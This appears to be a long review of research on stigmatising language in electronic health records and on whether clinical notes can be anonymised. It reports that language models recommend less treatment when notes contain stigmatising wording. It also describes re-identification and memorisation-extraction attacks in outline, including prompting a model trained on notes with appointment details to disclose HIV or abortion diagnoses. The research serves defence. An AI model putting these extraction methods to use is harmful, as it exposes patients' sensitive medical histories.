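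Ordinary medical phrases are harder to classify as stigmatising or neutral. A contributor to the health-policy outlet Tradeoffs (2022) objects to "complained of shortness of breath" and "denied chest pain", both from recent notes. Doctors learn these phrases as students and seldom intend any judgement by them, though a patient who reads the note may take offence. A study that counts them as stigmatising will find stigma in nearly every note.

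### How common it is, and for whom

Two American studies from 2022 are the usual starting point. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes from one academic hospital for words that diabetes and addiction organisations advise against. They flagged 1,197 notes (2.5%), and the share was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients after adjustment. The 2.5% is hard to reconcile with their word counts, because their list includes "failure", which occurs 25,899 times in the notes. Most of these uses must refer to heart or kidney failure, so the 2.5% presumably comes from a shorter list or a stricter rule.

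The other study, *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022), used machine learning to find sentences that described patients negatively, for example as "resistant" or "noncompliant", in 40,113 notes from a Chicago hospital. Tradeoffs reports that 8.2% of patients had at least one such sentence. The odds of having one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, according to the American Health Law Association's *Study Finds Black Patients More Likely to Have Negative Descriptors* (2022). If 5% of White patients had such a sentence, about 12% of comparable Black patients would.

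Science News' *Racial bias can seep into U.S. patients' medical notes* reports that the gap had disappeared in notes from March to October 2020. Sun's team suggests that staff may have held COVID-19 patients less responsible for their illness, and Sun adds that the Black Lives Matter protests may have made clinicians more aware of race.

Newer studies report much higher rates. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) applied a language model to the notes of 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the north-eastern US. The model flagged stigmatising language for 49.3% of all patients, 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of White patients. The rates are high partly because the study counts patients rather than notes, and each patient had about 11 notes. If only 6% of notes contained such language, independently of one another,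 49% of patients would have at least one such note.

The definition is also broad. "Complained of itching" counts as describing a difficult patient, and one example of marginalising language mentions cocaine use in pregnancy, which the baby's doctor needs to know about. The model was weakest at recognising doubt (F1 of 0.6) and found it in only 16 patients. Positive language was also more common for Black patients than for White patients (64.9% against 58.6%), so staff may simply have written more about them. Still, Black patients' odds of stigmatising language were 16% higher than White patients' after the team adjusted for insurance, marital status, type of birth and similar factors. The team estimated race from names and addresses for the 45% of records where it was missing.

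*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) used human readers to label 754 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, about half of them on gender-expansive patients (transgender, nonbinary and other people whose identity does not fit the usual male or female categories). The readers found stigmatising language in 62.3% of these patients' notes and 25.5% of the others. Much of the gap came from misgendering, such as writing "he" about a transgender woman. Excluding misgendering, the figure for gender-expansive patients was 41.8%, and their adjusted odds of having stigmatising language in their notes were still about twice those of other patients. Among the other patients, 48.1% of notes on Black patients contained stigmatising language, against 22.1% of notes on White patients.

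Xue and colleagues identified gender-expansive patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so their sample leaves out anyone whose notes never mention gender identity. Of the notes on gender-expansive patients, 46% concern people under 30, compared with 11% of the other notes. The main analysis adjusts for this age difference. A further check reportedly matched 307 notes from each group on age, race and language, but it is best disregarded because the ages in the study allow at most 180 matched notes per group.

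These percentages are not comparable, because some studies count notes and others count patients, and every team defined stigma differently. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a 2024 review, found the same variety in earlier work. The size of the racial difference varies, but all four studies found more stigmatising language about Black patients than about White patients, except in Sun's notes from 2020.

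### Why word lists overcount

Many clinics now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the final versions at outpatient clinics of the University of California, Irvine, searching both for 251 stigmatising terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafted sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Clinicians added 7,253 terms and removed 4,014, so the team concludes that editing can add more stigmatising language than it removes.

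The terms counted weaken this conclusion. "Control" makes up 6,935 of the 19,877 mentions in the drafts, or 35%, and doctors mostly use it when writing about blood pressure, pain or blood sugar. "Believes" makes up another 17%. The count also includes "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease.

Clinicians most often added "states", as in "patient states that he ran out of tablets". This is a standard way to mark what a patient reported, and it would make line 3 of the invented note clearer. They also added "declined" or "declines" 887 times. Huang and colleagues use "declined" to replace "refused" in their neutral cases, and Hulchafo and colleagues list "declines epidural" as an example of respect for the patient's autonomy. Studies therefore classify the same word as stigmatising, neutral or positive. Excluding "states", "declined" and "declines", clinicians still added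 more terms (about 5,200) than they removed (about 3,700). Plainly judgemental additions were rare, with "refused" added 109 times, "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare patient groups or test whether clinicians who write without the software use more or fewer of these terms. Word lists can also undercount stigmatising language. "Girlfriend requests bus token", which Beach called a dog whistle, contains no word a list would normally include.

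### Detectors that read the context

A better detector considers the words around a suspicious term. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) used 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV that earlier researchers had selected because they contained such a term. Annotators had read each sentence with up to 15 words on either side and judged 35.6% of them harmless. They judged 71.5% of the sentences about Black patients stigmatising, compared with 63.7% of those about White patients. A list that counts every use of a term alike may therefore understate the racial gap while overcounting stigma in general.

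The best general-purpose language model reached an F1 of 0.858 on these sentences with instructions alone and 0.901 with 32 labelled examples. A smaller model trained on 3,543 labelled sentences reached 0.931, but its errors differed more between groups defined by sex, age and race.

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, trained a language model to find stigmatising wording about addiction and compared it with a keyword search on notes from MIMIC-III and the University of Wisconsin.

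| Notes in the test | Keyword search, F1 | Trained model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, half of them stigmatising | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| MIMIC-III, only notes with an ambiguous term | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Wisconsin, half of them stigmatising | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Wisconsin, all notes (0.72% stigmatising) | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The ambiguous notes include phrases such as "junky cough", which a keyword search wrongly flags as an insult. The last row of the table is the closest to ordinary use. A detector that catches 98% of stigmatising notes and wrongly flags 2% of the others would correctly flag about 2,030 of the 288,130 Wisconsin notes and wrongly flag about 5,720. Nearly three-quarters of its flags would therefore be false. The F1 scores in the table average one score for stigmatising notes and one for all other notes. The score for the other notes must be close to 1, so the trained model's F1 on the stigmatising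 notes was only about 0.5.

The reference labels are debatable too, because two of the most common terms the team counted as stigmatising, "alcohol abuse" and "alcoholic cirrhosis", also appear as names in the American diagnosis list.

Small language models are unreliable at detecting stigmatising language without special training. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested two small Llama models on 3,643 notes. The best combination of settings classified 70.2% of the notes correctly, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Without examples in its prompt, the smaller model found only 2% of the stigmatising notes. Some of the errors were the same kind that word lists make, such as flagging "controlled diabetes".

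Detectors can also work less well for some patients than for others. Xue and colleagues found that a detector trained on other notes missed more of the stigmatising language about gender-expansive patients. After further training on their own notes, the rate at which it wrongly flagged harmless notes differed between the two groups by 15.8 percentage points. Setting a separate cutoff for each group cut this gap to 6.7 points with almost no change in accuracy, although the test had only 151 notes. Detectors cannot find stigma that was never written down, and Haldar and colleagues point out that stigma may depend on a clinician's tone or relationship with the patient.

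### The effect on doctors

In the best-known experiment, Saha, Beach and their colleagues gave trainee doctors one of two versions of a note, stigmatising or neutral, about a patient with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) reports more than 400 participants. According to the final figures in *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019), readers of the stigmatising note scored 20.3 on a scale of attitudes to the patient, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. On a scale of how actively they would treat his pain, the scores were 4.7 and 5.3.

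Later studies on addiction, including a 2025 randomised trial with trainees (cited by Huang and colleagues), suggest the same. These studies used written cases, so they show that wording can change a decision, but they don't measure how often it does so on a ward, where the doctor also sees the patient.

### A mortality model without the listed words

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, tested whether such wording harms a prediction model. They trained a model on MIMIC-III notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die during their stay, then trained it again after deleting a list of 33 stigmatising words and phrases. They also tried deleting the words only from notes by "central" clinicians, who shared the most patients with colleagues and used the words more. The table gives F1 scores for models that used notes from the first 24 hours.

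| Training notes | White patients | Black patients | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.11% | 61.14% | −2.97 points |
| All listed words deleted | 63.78% | 63.73% | −0.05 points |
| Deleted from central clinicians' notes only | 64.04% | 68.71% | +4.67 points |

Deleting all the listed words nearly closed the gap, mostly by improving predictions for Black patients. But when the model used notes from the whole stay, the gap was already small, and deletion moved it from 0.69 points in White patients' favour to 0.24 in Black patients' favour. Liu and colleagues recommend the central-clinician method as the fairest, although in the 24-hour data it produced a larger gap than the original one, in the opposite direction. Notes on Black patients made up only 7% of the data, and the scores have no margins of error. A score that moves by 7.6 points when a few words are deleted from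 the training text is probably unstable, so the near-zero gap of 0.05 may be partly due to chance.

The list is also a poor measure of stigma. It includes "compliance", "adherent", "user" and "narcotics", and 21.5% of all notes contained at least one listed word. In intensive care, "compliance" often means how easily a patient's lungs stretch on a ventilator, so deleting the listed words removed medical information as well as stigmatising language.

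For whole stays, deleting the stigmatising words raised the overall F1 from 64.68% to 66.36%. Before the deletion, the model flagged 46% of the notes on patients who died. The published scores imply that it flagged about 34% afterwards, and the F1 rose because there were fewer false alarms. A hospital that wanted early warning of deaths might prefer the original model.

One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to separate stigma from information. A man had fallen at home and lost consciousness, and his note described him as "very combative" when he came round. He later died. The model put his risk of death at 48%, and at 60% when the researchers hid the word "combative". They treat the word as stigmatising language that made the prediction worse. But aggression after a head injury can be a symptom of the injury, and patients who are awake enough to fight may survive more often than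 others. The word could therefore improve predictions on average and still have made this one worse.

More troublingly, adding a sentence to the same example saying that the patient was African American cut the estimated risk from 48% to 32%, while a sentence saying he was Caucasian made almost no difference. With "combative" hidden, the two sentences had similar effects. In the full test set, adding the African American sentence reduced the share of dying patients' notes that the model flagged from 46.3% to 40.6%.

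### One sentence in a written case

Liu's team trained a model that was small by current standards. Huang and colleagues, a Johns Hopkins team that includes Saha and Beach, tested nine leading language models released between April 2025 and March 2026, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinicians wrote one neutral case each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm. They also wrote 21 stigmatising changes for each case, seven of each type. The team varied how many changes a case contained and made 128 versions of every case, varying the patient's name, age, gender and, except for sickle cell disease, race. Each model answered 1,920 questions per condition.

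The models chose from four treatments, which the team scored 0, 50 or 100 according to how fully each met the patient's needs or requests. For the man with cirrhosis, repeating the advice to take his medicine scored 0. Adding either a hospital admission to drain fluid or a referral for a liver transplant scored 50, and adding both scored 100.

All nine models recommended less treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence caused a statistically significant change, and the effect grew with each increase in the number of sentences. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment the most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because there are no test results to counter a doctor's scepticism. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their treatment choices the most, and GLM-5.0 the least.

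The team also asked each model ten questions from a scale for clinicians, such as how much it respected the patient and whether he was likely to exaggerate. Scores fell for every model and condition, and language that blamed the patient lowered them more than language that doubted him. These answers could matter if the model drafts messages to patients, as some hospitals' software does, though they are not evidence that the model has feelings.

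Huang and colleagues compared the effect of wording with the effect of the patient's name, age, gender, race and sexual orientation. For treatment, they used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly a change is associated with the choice of answer, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). In their charts, the values are far larger for stigmatising language than for any demographic detail. They conclude that the main route for bias is shifting from stated identity to the wording of the notes. A developer who tests a model only by swapping "Black" for "White" could therefore miss the larger effect of wording.

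The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a demographic version changes only a name or a word or two, while a stigmatising version can change 21 phrases in a short case. Real notes seldom contain that much stigmatising language. Among the Irvine drafts with any listed term, the median was about one term per 200 words, and many of those terms were the word "control". The result for a single sentence is therefore the most relevant to practice. Another limitation is that the treatment score measures how much care a model recommends, and more care is not always better.

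The paired cases also differ in more than tone, although the team says that only the framing changed. In the neutral sickle cell case, the man "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while in the stigmatising one he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might prescribe differently after reading "frequently". In the neutral case, he missed an appointment because his new home was far from the bus stop. The stigmatising case mentions both the move and the missed appointment but does not connect them. These factual differences may therefore explain some of the difference in the models' output.

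### Why reasoning and rewriting helped only partly

In the main experiment, the models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The team then tried two remedies on the most biased model for each condition. One was to let the model reason at length before answering, which reduced the bias in treatment but did not remove it. This helped less as the number of stigmatising sentences grew, and with all 21 changes in the cirrhosis case, it made almost no difference for Gemini.

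Reasoning can help a model give more weight to vital signs and test results, which were identical in both versions. But if the note says that a patient "claims" to have stopped drinking, a model that reasons carefully may still treat the doctor's doubt as evidence, especially when the decision is about a liver transplant. The model can't determine from the note alone whether that doubt was justified, even if it reasons for longer.

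The other remedy was to have the same model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from the new version, which worked less well than reasoning. Huang and colleagues think this is because the models fail to detect much stigmatising language even though it influences them. That is plausible, but the rewriting instructions suggest another cause. They required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. A model that follows them can change "no-showed" to "did not attend", but it can't specify how often "frequently" was or supply a reason that the doctor left out.

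The team did not try a separate model for the rewriting, which it considered largely impractical for hospitals. A separate model seems worth testing, since trained detectors do much better than keyword searches. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

### Whether cleaning removes bias, information or both

A word can distort predictions even when clinicians only use it truthfully. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients. In each group, 300 patients miss their medicines and have a 40% chance of readmission, while the other 700 have a 10% chance, so the average risk in each group is 19%. Clinicians write "non-compliant" only about patients who miss their medicines, but they write it about 240 of those 300 patients in the Black group and 120 of the 300 in the White group.

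A model that learns from the word scores those 360 patients at 40% and everyone else at about 14%. Black patients then average 20.5% and White patients 17.5%, although their true risk is the same. Deleting the word makes the averages equal, because everyone now scores 19%, but the model can no longer find any of the 600 patients who need help with their medicines. In this example, a pharmacy record that shows who collected their medicines would give every patient the right score and leave no gap between the groups.

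Whether deleting stigmatising words helps depends on what the model predicts. If the label is an outcome such as readmission, "non-compliant" may carry real information about missed treatment. If the label is a past decision, such as whether a doctor prescribed strong painkillers, the word may predict it well because it made the doctor less willing to prescribe them. Deleting the word would then remove one route for bias, but the rest of the note can still reveal race. Developers who clean notes should report how many true cases the model misses in each group before and after cleaning, because an average score can rise while the model misses more deaths, as happened in Liu's study.

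When a note records the fact behind a judgement, replacing the judgement with that fact is better than deleting it. In the invented note, a program could replace "non-compliant" with "missed his water tablets for a week because he could not afford them", since line 2 gives the reason. Without line 2, the program could only have produced "did not take his tablits". That wording is more polite, but it gives a model no sign that the man needed a cheaper drug.

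## Whether notes can be made anonymous

Hospitals remove identifying details from notes so that they can share them with researchers, software companies or other hospitals. De-identification software looks for names, dates and numbers and usually leaves social facts alone. Keeping those facts for use in prediction creates a privacy risk, because a job or a family tragedy can also identify a patient.

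### Safe Harbor and expert determination

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. One, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, places smaller than a state, phone and record numbers, photographs, exact ages over 89 and every part of a date except the year. The last kind is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify the patient.

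Expert determination relies on an estimate of risk instead. Someone with suitable statistical training must conclude that the recipient has only a very small chance of identifying anyone, even after combining the record with other reasonably available information, and must document the reasoning. The rule doesn't define "very small" numerically. An expert can let a university team keep exact dates under a strict contract, or remove an unusual job that isn't on the checklist. This takes more time and money than running a program, and two experts may disagree. Safe Harbor is easier to automate, and the makers of MIMIC used it.

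Safe Harbor would remove only one word, "March", from the invented note about the man with heart failure. His age, his three admissions, the lost apartment, the cousin's sofa and the tears about work would all stay.

### How ordinary details narrow the search

Suppose a note describes a 58-year-old man who has heart failure, is on his third admission this year and has lost his apartment. His cousin would recognise him at once. A stranger would have to narrow the search, but this can go quickly. If the hospital has 50,000 patients, half of them men, and one man in 60 is 58 years old, about 417 men match. If one in 20 of those has heart failure, 21 remain, and if one in ten of the 21 is on his third admission this year, two remain. The lost apartment would probably identify him. None of these details is rare, and real details tend to occur together, so they narrow the search less than this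 calculation suggests, but a long note contains dozens of them.

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, showed in 2000 that sex, birth date and ZIP code together single out about 87% of Americans. Safe Harbor removes the birth date and the ZIP code, but other combinations of details can also identify people. Sweeney later studied hospital discharge data from Washington State, which gave the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses. She matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records using only news reports (cited in Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*).

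Notes add events that may also appear in newspapers or on social media, such as a house fire or the death of a child. But the Washington data contained no notes, so extracting a few named fields and discarding the text does not solve the problem. A row that lists a patient's age, diagnosis, job and housing can be as unusual as a paragraph from a note.

### Predicting what the software removed

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that no amount of de-identification can make clinical notes anonymous. A patient's illnesses and hobbies are related to her address and birth date because all of them depend on the circumstances of her life. De-identification software deletes the address and birth date but leaves the illnesses and hobbies, so a model can use what remains to infer what was deleted. In their example, a de-identified note records that a patient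 is pregnant and loves dressage, a form of competitive horse riding. A reader can infer that she is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area.

The team collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed identifying details with Philter, a widely used rule-based program. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the remaining text the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance (public or private), whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. They tested it on patients whose notes were not used in training.

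The model predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. After training on only 1,000 notes, it did better than random guessing on all six attributes. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because always naming the most common borough may also beat it. The test on boroughs was the most informative.

| What the model read | AUROC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50.00% |
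| Diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35% |
| Original note, with identifiers | 82.78% |

Scrubbing removed only 4.43 of the 32.78 points by which the original notes beat guessing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that Safe Harbor treats as safe to share. Part of the signal may instead come from identifiers that Philter missed. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, found that Philter missed about 76 of 889 identifiers in a set of Boston nursing notes. NYU Langone has three sites, so a building name that Philter overlooked could reveal the borough even if the note mentioned no hobbies or illnesses. The original notes also gave only moderately accurate predictions, presumably because many of them never state an address, so there was little for scrubbing to remove.

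The diagnosis result avoids both problems. It is weak, at 8.57 points above guessing, but it supports the central argument because a hospital can't remove the diagnosis from a note and keep the note useful.

### From a guess to a name

The attacker in this study tries to identify someone by comparing the model's guesses with a list of patients and picking at random from everyone who matches. The risk of identification is the chance that the matching group contains the right patient, divided by the size of the group. If the group has 50 people and contains the right patient 17% of the time, the risk is 0.17/50, or 0.34%. Allowing more guesses, such as Manhattan or Brooklyn instead of Manhattan alone, makes the group more likely to contain the patient but also larger.

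The team tried every combination of the model's guesses, and the highest risk was 0.34%, or about one patient in 294. Always guessing the most common value gave a risk of at most 0.0091%, about 37 times lower.

Jiang and colleagues then apply the 0.34% to the 278 million people who live in American cities and warn of more than 800,000 exposed patients. The product is about 945,000, but the bigger problem is that the rate depends on how many people the attacker has to search. The team ran the attack on about 17,000 patients, and 0.34% of them is 58 people. If the attacker has to search 278 million people with no more information, a matching group of 50 grows to about 820,000. The risk per person falls in proportion, so the expected number of correct matches among all 278 million is still about 58.

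The baseline suggests that the pool was this small. A group that holds a tenth of the pool includes the right patient a tenth of the time, and dividing that chance by the number of people in the group gives one over the size of the pool, whatever the group's size. A baseline of 0.0091% therefore implies a pool of roughly 11,000 people, much closer to the 17,000 test patients than to the hospital's full 170,283.

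The larger estimate holds only if the attacker can first narrow every note to a pool of about 17,000 patients, for instance by knowing which hospital it came from and having that hospital's patient list. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker with the complete patient database, and say that a partial one would make the attack harder. The list must also show when each patient visited and how they were insured, which a public register such as the voter roll does not. An insurer, a billing contractor or a thief with a stolen database might have such a list for one hospital, but probably not for the whole country.

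However, the 0.34% estimate may be too low for some patients. The six attributes allow only 5,760 combinations, so each would match about 48,000 city dwellers on average, even if every prediction were correct. An attacker searching nationally would need other details, most of them social. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could look these up online and pick the right person from the group. They did not test this, but it is plausible, and people with unusual lives would be the easiest to find.

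Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, reached a much higher re-identification rate with a better-informed attacker. They masked notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and trained a model to match each note to one of several thousand patient profiles listing details such as birth date, address and race. Even when the best of three de-identification tools masked over 20% of the text, the model matched 9% of the notes to the right patient.

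Morris and colleagues deliberately chose notes that contained many of the details in the profiles, so ordinary notes would probably be harder to match to patients. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes depended on ordinary details. In one case, the model identified a patient from age, gender and city alone because nobody else in the database shared all three. Many people in a city-wide database would share them. The researchers acknowledge that their measure changes with the size of the database. The same note can therefore be safe with one recipient and unsafe with another. Expert determination takes this into account, while the Safe Harbor checklist is the same for every recipient.

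### Models that memorise notes

A hospital may share a model trained on its notes instead of the notes themselves. A language model is trained to predict the words in its training text, and it can learn to reproduce whole passages, especially ones that are repeated many times. Clinicians often copy old notes forward, which makes this more likely.

The early tests were fairly reassuring. Lehman and colleagues (2021) tried to recover patients' names and conditions from a version of BERT trained on MIMIC-III and could not meaningfully do so. Jagannatha and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who already has a note and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. Li and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the beginning of a note and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced. Most attackers don't have any part of the note, so the last two tests provide little evidence of what a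 nosy acquaintance could learn.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 378,035 notes from 192 American family practices, with the patients' names left in. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, depression and a past abortion. The researchers then gave the model some facts about a patient, varying them to represent what an attacker might know. They had the model write a clinical note and checked whether it disclosed the diagnosis.

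| What the attacker knows | Abortion, AUROC | HIV, AUROC | Depression, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job, marital status, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name, birth date, and the date, doctor and place of the last visit | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The details in the last row appear on an appointment reminder, so a relative or a member of the billing staff could easily have them. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained passages copied word for word from the patient's real notes, and these passages came from an average of nearly three visits.

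The model was also tested on similar patients whose notes it had never seen, to check that it had memorized the diagnoses and was not inferring them from the details it was given. With appointment details, its average AUROC over the six diagnoses was 0.22 higher for the patients in its training data than for the others, but there was no difference with age, job and family details alone.

The most alarming figures need some adjustment. The AUROCs count only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV. Half of the test patients had the condition, and when the model disclosed an abortion from appointment details, it was right 98% of the time. In the full training group, 7.7% of patients had had an abortion, and at that rate such disclosures would be right about 80% of the time, which is still accurate enough to do serious harm.

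Measures of how much text a model reproduces can also overstate the privacy risk. Of the words the model reproduced after seeing appointment details, 36% were template phrases such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. But among passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, so clinicians' copying between notes probably helped the model memorise them.

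The attack worked because the training notes linked a name and a visit to a medical history. Removing names and dates before training should break most of those links, though Ronaghi and colleagues did not test this. They warn that details about occupation, family and place could still connect a patient to a record. The model they tested had not had the later training that makes a chatbot refuse requests. Jiang and colleagues recommend protecting a model trained on de-identified notes as carefully as the notes themselves. A model that returns only a risk score reveals much less to an attacker than one that writes text.

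### Facts the patient never disclosed

A model can also infer information that no note contains, as Jiang's team did when they predicted the income of a patient's neighbourhood. Such inferences can be poor when the model has very little information. Given appointment details for patients whose notes were not in the training data, the model of Ronaghi and colleagues had an average AUROC of about 0.52, which is close to guessing. A full set of notes gives a model much more information, as the experiments on predicting race showed.

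De-identification offers no protection here, because the hospital that runs the prediction model knows who the patient is. Correct and incorrect inferences can both cause harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients drink heavily and have told nobody. A model flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 who do not drink heavily. If the software writes "probable alcohol misuse" in the records of everyone flagged, it reveals what 40 patients had chosen not to disclose and gives 95 others a false label, which other clinicians may then copy.

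In the invented note, the man was tearful when a clinician asked about work. A model might infer that he is depressed or has been fired, though he said neither. If a nurse asks him instead, he can decide what to say.

### Finding more of the identifiers

Better detection of identifying details is the most obvious defence. Burkin, an independent researcher, combined older detectors with a language model that runs on a single graphics card, so no text has to leave the hospital. The table gives results for four tools on the Boston nursing notes.

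| Tool | Identifiers found | Share of removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Burkin's combination, set to miss as few as possible | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Burkin's combination, set to remove less | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| deid, an older rule-based tool | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% |

The first setting missed 10 of 889 identifiers. Nearly half of what it removed was not an identifier, but because identifiers are rare in these notes, it deleted only 0.57% of the ordinary text, compared with 7.81% for Philter. Philter did well partly because its makers had developed it on these same notes. When Burkin asked the language model to check its own findings, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers, so a second check by the same model can make privacy worse.

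The first setting missed 1,371 identifiers in 494 discharge summaries, or nearly three per summary. Both sets of notes came from one hospital, and invented identifiers had replaced the real ones, so results elsewhere could differ.

Large models are also slow. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, measured 2,446 words per second for a small model based on BERT and about ten for the much larger Llama-70B. The Penn Medicine notes that Steinkamp and colleagues counted contain about 33 billion words. On the same hardware, the small model would need about five months to process them and the large one more than a century. After training on 1,000 labelled notes from the same source as the test notes, the small model also found slightly more identifiers (99% against 97%).

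All these percentages assume that human annotators labelled every identifier. Palacios and colleagues tested this assumption at Texas Children's Hospital, using 100 cancer notes in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Language models flagged 414 more. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifiers. They were mostly local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital, the names of buildings and the codes of operating rooms. A general tool has no basis for flagging such terms, but in a children's cancer ward, a named building, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify one child.

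The expert added the missing labels to the ten notes with the largest discrepancies. A standard prompt had seemed to catch 97.2% of the identifiers in those notes, but the figure fell to 84.7% with the new labels. The drop would be smaller for most notes. A simple change to the prompt, naming four kinds of local identifier, recovered 48 of the 61 identifiers that the best model had missed. The team wrote the new prompt after studying errors on the same notes, so another hospital would need to write and test its own.

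### Substitutes, noise and synthetic notes

A hospital can replace identifiers with realistic fake ones instead of blanking them out. If a program finds 95 of 100 names and blanks them out, the five that remain are obviously real. If it replaces the 95 with invented names, a reader sees 100 names and can't tell which five are real.

Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, released 1,381 Stanford notes in this form. They shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so that the gaps between events stayed correct. As a result, a researcher can no longer tell whether a patient came in during a heatwave or the week after a benefit cut.

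Substitution also works only on identifiers that the software finds, and the best language models in this study found at most 66% of locations. A smaller model that a hospital can run itself found 55% of them. It found 79% of hospital names in the Stanford notes but only 39% in an older public collection. Substitution doesn't change what the note says about the man's job, his cousin or his sofa.

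Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. In its standard form, including one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. Some methods apply a version of this idea to text by randomly replacing each word with one of similar meaning.

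In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested two differentially private methods on 102 intensive-care notes. To measure how useful the altered notes were, they trained a program to tell drugs from disorders. Its F1 was 0.91 with the original notes and never exceeded about 0.51 with the altered ones. The most useful settings had an ε in the hundreds, where the team acknowledges that the formal privacy guarantee means very little, since the factor e^ε has more than 220 digits at ε = 512.

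Removing identifiers with a language model alone left the notes as useful as before for this task, but GPT-4o, the best of five models, missed 310 of 879 identifiers, including those left partly visible. Leakage stayed below 10% only when a language model removed identifiers first and random word swaps followed.

Developers can also have a model write synthetic notes about invented patients. Jiang and colleagues consider this promising if the generator has a differential privacy guarantee. Without that guarantee, a generator trained on real notes can memorise and reproduce parts of them. Synthetic text also tends to be tidier than real notes. On a public set of invented clinical queries, several of the tools Burkin tested found over 99% of identifiers, including one that had found only 77% in the nursing notes.

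Since none of these methods removes the risk, Jiang and colleagues also propose vetting researchers more strictly for riskier data, auditing access regularly, and telling patients that de-identification lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. MIMIC's access rules already cover some of this.

### What removal costs the reader

De-identification software that removes too much can delete facts that a prediction needs. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, took 500 mistaken removals from each of several tools and had a computer scientist and a physician judge whether each one changed clinically relevant information. On MIMIC-III discharge summaries, 50% of the mistaken removals by Llama 3.3 did so, compared with 89% of those by a tool called Deidentify. On referral letters from Alberta, the share was 18% for Llama and lower for the other tools. Physicians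 rated most of these changes as serious.

An older automatic check misses much of this damage because it only compares the diagnosis codes predicted from the note before and after scrubbing. If a tool deletes the patient's job or the fact that he lives alone, the codes stay the same and the check shows no loss. A hospital that plans to extract social facts from scrubbed notes should therefore also run the extraction on the original notes and count how many facts were lost.

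### Who gets less protection

Zambare and colleagues also tested whether software removes identifiers equally well for different groups of patients. They trained models on notes with typical American identifiers, then tested them on notes with names, addresses and phone numbers typical of other language communities. BERT's recall was 99% on American identifiers, 83% on French ones, 80% on Mandarin and Hindi ones, 77% on Spanish ones and 75% on Bengali ones. At those rates, about one in four identifiers would remain in the notes of a patient with a Bengali name and address, compared with one in a hundred for a patient with typical American details. Llama-70B's recall was at least 95% for all five other styles, but it also removed more ordinary text.

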